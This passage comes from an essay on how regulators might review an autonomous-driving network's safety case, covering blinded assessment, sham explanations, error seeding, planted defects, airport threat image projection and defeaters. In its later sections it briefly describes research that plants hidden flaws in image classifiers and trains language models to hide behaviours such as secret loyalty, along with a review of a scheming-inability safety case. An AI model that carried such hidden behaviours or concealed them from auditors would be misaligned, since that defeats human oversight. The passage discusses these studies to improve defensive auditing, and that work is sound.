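*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, advises hospitals to keep a similar record of the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and to look for changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice. The assessor in this protocol therefore records a probability and a list of tests as well as a verdict, because an explanation that leaves the verdict at "accept" may still persuade the assessor to drop a night-time test.

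| Comparison | What the authority learns from it |
|---|---|
| First predictions against what the car did | How well the assessor understands the network from its driving alone |
| Predictions after real explanations against those after shams | Whether the content helps anyone anticipate the network |
| Change in probability after real explanations against that after shams | How much confidence comes from the content and how much from having an explanation at all |
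| List of tests before and after the explanations | Whether explanations lead assessors to test less |
| Probability before and after the developer's reading | How much the developer's account persuades on its own |

In an invented example, an assessor predicts 14 of 20 scenes correctly and puts the probability that the claim holds at 70%. After seeing the real explanations, the assessor again predicts 14 correctly but raises the probability to 85%. Another assessor, who sees only the sham explanations, goes from 70% to 83%. Nearly all of the extra confidence therefore came from seeing any explanation, real or sham, and the authority should give the explanations almost no weight. They would deserve more credit if the real set had raised the correct predictions to 18 and the sham set had left them at 14.

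One assessor and 20 scenes can't settle this, because a rise from 14 to 18 could easily be luck. Practice would also make the result harder to interpret, since Green and Chen's participants made better unaided estimates once they had seen the model's answers to earlier cases. An authority would need to pool results from several assessors, with half seeing the shams first.

### What assessors would lose

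Withholding information can deprive an assessor of facts they need. An assessor cannot judge a stop without knowing the speed, the sensors' range and the conditions that the manufacturer wants approved. A stop from 30 km/h in daylight means something different from a stop from 90 km/h in fog. Forensic examiners have long made a similar objection, arguing that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, who modelled how irrelevant information can lower an examiner's threshold for declaring a match. Even a small drop can greatly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

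That reply applies only to information that is irrelevant to the task. The developer's safety argument is relevant, and the European rules require assessors to check that it is understandable and logical. So assessors in a driving review can be shown the argument later, but they must see it. They should have the speed and the approved conditions from the start, because these don't suggest any particular answer about what the network responds to.

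Withholding information that people expect can also mislead them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports a study that hid some of an AI's predictions from hospital clinicians. The false negatives were conditions that the clinicians missed. An assessor might likewise take a missing heatmap as a sign that there was nothing to worry about, so the coordinator should say which items are still to come.

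Blinding is harder in small teams. A technical service may have two people on a project, both of whom watched the track tests and know how the network tends to behave. The engineer who built the network will recognise its clips. But an assessor can record a verdict before opening the developer's file without a second person's help, and software could shuffle the scenes and log the answers. Shams are more demanding, and their effects may persist. In the 1980 experiment on risk-taking and firefighters, people kept much of their belief even after the researchers told them that the evidence was invented. An assessor persuaded by a sham may likewise keep some of the false belief after learning the truth. It would be safer to use shams in training exercises, or with a colleague who does not sign the approval.

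Committing to a verdict can also make people stubborn, as the radiologists' 5% suggests. An assessor who has written "accept" may dismiss a strange heatmap in step 4, even though strange heatmaps are usually more informative than plausible ones. The protocol can reduce this risk by making "not yet shown" the starting verdict, so that an assessor who is reluctant to change it errs toward caution.

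The most serious objection is that a blinded reviewer can still be unaware of the defect. Withholding the heatmap stops it from steering the assessor away from the bollard, but provides no evidence that the bollard matters. The assessor might list the bollard in step 2, or a random scene might show a pedestrian with no post or bollard nearby, so that the car drives on and the prediction fails. But in the city where every crossing has a painted bar, every random clip would contain the bar, the assessor's predictions would all come true, and a careful blinded review would end in approval.

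## Do planted defects and adversarial review help?

An authority that approves the network from the city with the painted kerbs will probably discover its mistake only when a car fails to stop somewhere else. Without a complete list of a network's defects, nobody knows how many a review has missed. Software engineers had the same problem with bugs, and in the early 1970s some began planting them.

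Harlan Mills of IBM used this method, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults a program still contained. An engineer adds known faults, and testers then search the program without knowing which faults are planted. Suppose the engineer plants 20 faults and the testers find 15 of them, along with 9 faults that nobody planted. They have found 75% of the planted faults. If they are equally good at finding natural ones, the 9 they found are 75% of the total:

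9 / 0.75 = 12

The program therefore had about 12 natural faults, of which 3 remain. This estimate assumes that planted and natural faults are equally hard to find. If the testers were half as likely to find a natural fault as a planted one, the 9 they found would be 37.5% of the total, so the program would have had 24 natural faults and 15 would remain.

### Scoring a review team

Suppose an organiser gives a review team 40 driving networks, 20 with a planted spurious cue and 20 without, and the team flags 6 of the defective networks and 2 of the sound ones. The team's hit rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The organiser needs both figures, because a team that flagged every network would have a 100% hit rate.

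Psychologists combine the two into a measure of sensitivity called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for a team that can't tell the two kinds of network apart. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve:

*d*′ = *z*(0.30) − *z*(0.10) = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76

Given one defective and one sound network, a team with this score would pick out the defective one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

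The score is very uncertain, because a team that flags 6 of 20 defective networks could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 12% to 54% (95% interval). If the team had picked eight of the 40 networks at random, six or more would have been defective about 12% of the time.

This team accepts 90% of sound networks and 70% of defective ones. These are the same rates as in the earlier invented example of plausible heatmaps, so the team's acceptance would raise the probability that a network is sound only from 0.80 to 0.84. Planted defects are a way to measure these rates.

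The organiser can find out what explanations add by having comparable teams review the same networks with and without them. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes.

| Review | Defective networks flagged | Sound networks flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.76 |
| With explanations, reviewers reassured | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.61 |
| With explanations, reviewers more suspicious | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.78 |
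| With explanations, reviewers better informed | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1.53 |

Reassured reviewers miss more defects, as we would expect if explanations cause overtrust. Suspicious reviewers catch twice as many defects as before, but only because they flag more of everything. Only the better-informed reviewers have learned something about the networks. Another team could review sham explanations as a control.

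Twenty defective networks are too few for this comparison. The organiser would need about 42 independent judgements of defective networks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 30% to 60%.

### What airports learned from fake threats

Planted targets may also keep people alert. Radar stations once showed operators artificial aircraft because they lost concentration when they watched for rare events all day. Many airports now do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out immediately whether a suspected weapon was a fake.

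People tend to miss things that rarely appear. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a laboratory baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Assessors may miss defects for the same reason if most of the networks they review are sound.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for this, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of trials with many targets and feedback helped people find rare targets, and these also led to more false alarms. Chen and Howe report that decoys worked only if they belonged to the same category as the target. A water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. Planting painted kerbs might therefore make assessors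 more alert to kerbs without helping them notice that a network overlooks cyclists at dusk.

Chen and Howe tested planted targets in two experiments, each with 34 young adults. Participants searched noisy images for a letter T in the first experiment and for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours in the second. The usual practice of having two people check each image was compared with having one person check it while also seeing many extra images that always had a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants knew their purpose. With the extra images, participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they did not become convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe cite two studies of professionals in which bursts of targets did improve this ability, among baggage screeners and among cytologists,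 who check cell samples for cancer.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses the largest record from actual work, about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners whose hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a smuggled item.

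Screeners' performance on planted threats is some guide to their performance on real objects, but they caught a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items, so the fakes made them look better than they were. Their hit rate on the fakes also rose over the four years, perhaps because they improved or because they came to recognise the images. The airport used the fakes throughout, so the study can't show whether they made anyone more vigilant.

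The study also indicates how many planted defects a fair test of an individual would need. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person. They found that a standard formula accurately predicted how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

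*r*ₙ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 20 fakes instead of 100, *k* is 0.2 and reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. If assessors differ about as much as screeners do, a test with 20 defective networks would be too unreliable to decide fairly who is fit to assess cars. It would still be useful for comparing review methods if many assessors took part.

### Searching for flaws that someone planted

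In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested tools for inspecting networks by planting 12 flaws in an image classifier. They did this by training the classifier further on altered data. One flaw made it likely to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. They then used nine tools that generate or select images likely to trigger a chosen wrong answer, and showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options.

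Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, and even with the best single tool, people were right no more than 50% of the time. No tool worked for flaws triggered by a visual style, such as a picture redrawn with the texture of jaguar fur. Most of the 16 heatmap methods tested struggled to mark a trigger better than a simple edge detector, even on images that contained one, which an assessor would seldom have.

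Specialists did better in a later contest. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited teams to find four more undisclosed flaws in the same network, using any method. The five entries got 15 of the 20 answers right, and two found all four flaws. The flaws were not obvious, since each trigger worked only 18% to 40% of the time. But both winning methods compared the flawed network with a clean one, and an assessor is unlikely to have a clean version of the network under review.

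A tool can also produce good evidence without helping the reviewer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting them. The auditor, an AI agent rather than a person, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, while one meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3%. Some tools that gave accurate clues when tested on their own didn't help the agent, because it rarely used them, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

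Developers should also score heatmap methods by what reviewers find with them, because a method may mark a planted hospital tag correctly and still leave reviewers no better at rejecting the network. The score should include how often a tool leads reviewers to accuse a sound model. AuditBench can't measure this, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses.

### Recording doubts and arguing the other side

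Planted defects measure how well reviewers search. Adversarial review tries to make them search harder. In safety engineering, this often starts with a list of defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim or the support for it might fail. Eliminative argumentation is a method that builds confidence in a claim by answering these doubts one by one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, which would look like this for the claim that the network brakes for pedestrians:

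- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log in which the car drove on when someone stepped out between two vans.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that the developer chose this heatmap from a hundred.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow from the evidence. The heatmap may be accurate, but its bright patch covers both the woman and the bollard.

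*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that engineers search for defeaters systematically and record them in the safety case, partly to counter confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this approach, a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. Assessors can add defeaters too, as in an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that includes an assessor's doubts as undercutting defeaters.

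*Assurance 2.0* also describes the counter-case, a full argument that the system is *not* acceptably safe. A separate team writing one for the network with the painted kerbs would start from the claim that the car does not reliably brake for pedestrians, then look for other explanations of its good record. That team would have more reason than the developer to ask what all the successful stops had in common. Koehler's account of explanation suggests that people would take the opposite claim more seriously if they treated it as true. No experiment seems to have tested this on safety assessors.

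Engineers use defeaters in practice. The machine-protection safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which *CoDefeater* (2024) used as test material, records 103 of them. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 interviewees (63%) had used arguments of this kind. But they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, and some cases contained many that could have been ordinary claims, which might inflate confidence. For example, "The camera might be unplugged" is an easy doubt to answer, but ten like it would make a case look thoroughly tested. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each defeater was dismissed so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

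That evidence shows that people use defeaters but gives little indication of whether defeaters help them find flaws. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a list to guide the search but leaves user studies to future work. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside team examined Google DeepMind's argument that a language model was unable to scheme. Two reviewers each took a branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team found undefined terms, missing justifications and an incomplete main claim, among other faults. This shows that outsiders can find problems a developer has left in, but without a complete list of the argument's flaws, there is no way to know what this team missed.

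### How much do two reviewers overlap?

A small study gives some idea of how much one reviewer misses. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently look for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. In one, about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, the reviewers found 15 and 18 fallacies. Only 4 were on both lists, for a total of 29. The lists differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring faulty inference after its first few appearances, while the other marked it every time.

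Their results for another case, about air-traffic control across Europe, allow a rough version of Mills's calculation. Reviewer A found 10 fallacies and reviewer B found 8, including 4 of the 10 that A found. If B found the same share, 40%, of all the fallacies, the total would be 8 / 0.40 = 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about 6 would remain undetected.

The numbers are so small that the estimate is little more than an illustration. It is also likely to be too low, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws. A flaw that neither reviewer would think of, such as the painted bar, doesn't affect the calculation. The third case, about storing radioactive waste, shows another problem with having no answer key. One reviewer found no fallacies and the other found three, and they later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning. Greenwell and colleagues planned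 controlled trials to test whether a list of common fallacies makes reviewers more accurate, but the paper has no results from them.

### Testing an explanation by changing the scene

A reviewer who suspects that the painted bar caused the braking still has to test that suspicion. It is better to treat the explanation as a hypothesis, predict how the car would respond to a change in the scene if the hypothesis were true, and then make the change and check. Another heatmap would not be enough, because heatmaps can highlight a bar that the network ignores.

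Suppose the heatmap for a crossing in the city with the painted kerbs highlights the pedestrian. The hypothesis is that the network brakes for the pedestrian. An adversarial reviewer adds three others: it brakes for the bar, for either one, or only when both are present. The original clip fits all four hypotheses, but edited versions can be used to distinguish between them.

| Scene | Responds to the pedestrian | Responds to the bar | Responds to either | Needs both |
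|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and bar | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Pedestrian, no bar | Stops | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Bar, no pedestrian | Drives on | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

An engineer who removed only the pedestrian could be misled. If the car then drove on, the result would seem to confirm the heatmap, but a network that stops only when both a pedestrian and a bar are present would also drive on. That network would hit a pedestrian in a city without bars. Testing a scene with a pedestrian and no bar would expose this danger.

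Planted defects can check whether the test works. The engineer trains a copy of the network to rely on the bar and runs the same edited clips through it. If the copy still stops when the bar is gone, the editing may have left a trace of white paint, and the real network's pass means little. The engineer should also try erasing an equally large piece of plain kerb. If the car's behaviour changes, the editing itself is affecting the network.

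Casper and colleagues were similarly concerned in 2023 that a machine-generated patch can fool a network through a pattern people can't see, so one of their methods pastes pieces of real photographs into other photographs instead. On a test track, engineers can avoid image editing by covering the bar with grey paint, much as the CW-Net researchers moved the traffic cone.

Passing these tests does not rule out failures. If the car stops in all 60 clips with the bar removed, its true failure rate in similar scenes could still be almost 5% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

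Software could also test cues nobody suspects by erasing each object and marking in turn. A scene with 15 items needs only 15 such edits, but some networks respond only to combinations, and testing every pair would take 105 more. Testing the car in a city with different road markings is cruder but might reveal the problem sooner.

### Fake flaws, retraining costs and friendly opponents

Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Fake threats in airport X-ray images can also look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 fake-threat images, and 34% contained visible artifacts or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of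 a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the artifacts may get good scores without getting better at finding guns.

How a flaw is planted also affects how often it is found. In AuditBench, the best tool helped the agent identify more than 80% of behaviours planted through documents that described them. It helped much less when the models had learned the behaviours from example conversations. A review team's score on one kind of planted defect may therefore not apply to others.

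However, real networks do pick up similar flaws by themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), on a US intelligence research programme into hidden flaws in AI, describes "natural" flaws that networks learn from shortcuts in their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. A painted bar at every crossing is a shortcut of this kind. If planted defects are generally easier to find, a poor score is more informative than a good one, because a team that finds only 30% of the easy defects will probably do worse on the difficult ones.

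Planting flaws is less practical in driving networks than in image classifiers. Casper and colleagues needed only a short round of extra training to plant their 12 flaws, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. Reviewers might be able to identify defective driving networks from a similar drop, so the sound ones would need the same amount of extra training on normal data. The planted copies must also never reach a car, because nobody can yet remove such a flaw and be certain that it is gone, according to Reese and colleagues.

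Planting flaws in the review package takes much less work than planting them in a network, and an authority could start without training any networks. The organiser could swap in a heatmap from another clip, or include a claim about night driving that rests only on daytime tests. This would show whether assessors check the evidence, but not whether they can find a spurious cue inside a network.

Adversaries who depend on the developer for their next contract may raise only doubts that the developer can easily answer. The authority could reduce this risk by choosing the team itself and paying it the same amount whatever it concludes. It could also plant defective networks or flawed documents in the material, without telling the team or the developer's project staff which they are. Covert airport tests work similarly, since the screeners don't know which passenger is carrying the knife. A team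 that goes easy on the developer would then probably miss the planted defects too, which would give the authority a reason to doubt its clean report on the real network.
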